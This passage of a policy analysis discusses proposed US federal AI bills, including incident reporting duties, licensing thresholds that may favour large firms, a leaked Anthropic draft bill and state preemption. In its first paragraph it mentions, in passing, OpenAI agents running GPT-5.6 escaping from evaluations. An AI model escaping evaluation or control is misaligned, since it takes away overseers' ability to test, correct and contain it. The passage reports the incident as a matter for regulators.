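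Federal officials already have some influence over releases. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The day before, OpenAI had restarted the evaluations from which its agents, some running a version of GPT-5.6, would soon escape. A break-in had just interrupted those evaluations. If officials did not know about it, they approved the release without information that a reporting duty could have given them.

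The SAFE AI Act would give officials more power than the other bills would, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would have to rely largely on what developers chose to reveal.

### Rules that suit the largest firms

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and compliance staff, so heavy rules may protect them from smaller rivals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act could make it harder for a new company to compete, depending on where Congress sets the threshold.

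The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because its requirement for continuous outside assessment applies only to developers with revenues above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Companies of that size can afford it, and start-ups would be exempt. The thresholds would also exempt most businesses that only use agents, which leaves their accidents to the courts.

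Large firms may gain more from weak rules than from heavy ones. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill. Lawmakers should be particularly wary when a firm that has just had an accident offers to define which accidents count, even though companies are entitled to propose laws and know things that legislators need to know.

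Industry pressure continues after a law passes. Most of the organisations that responded to the Treasury's consultation on the Senior Managers Regime were financial firms and their trade associations. Many of their complaints were sensible, but the customers and shareholders who benefit from a manager's caution rarely say so in consultations. An AI regulator would also hear mainly from AI laboratories unless it sought views from the people their agents could harm.

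State laws provide some protection if the federal law is weak. A Senate draft in September would have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and so would parts of the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July. None of the three main proposals in December would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office. Developers may therefore have to follow several sets of rules, which is expensive. Congress could reduce the cost by agreeing on one form and one deadline for incident reports while leaving the states free to demand more.
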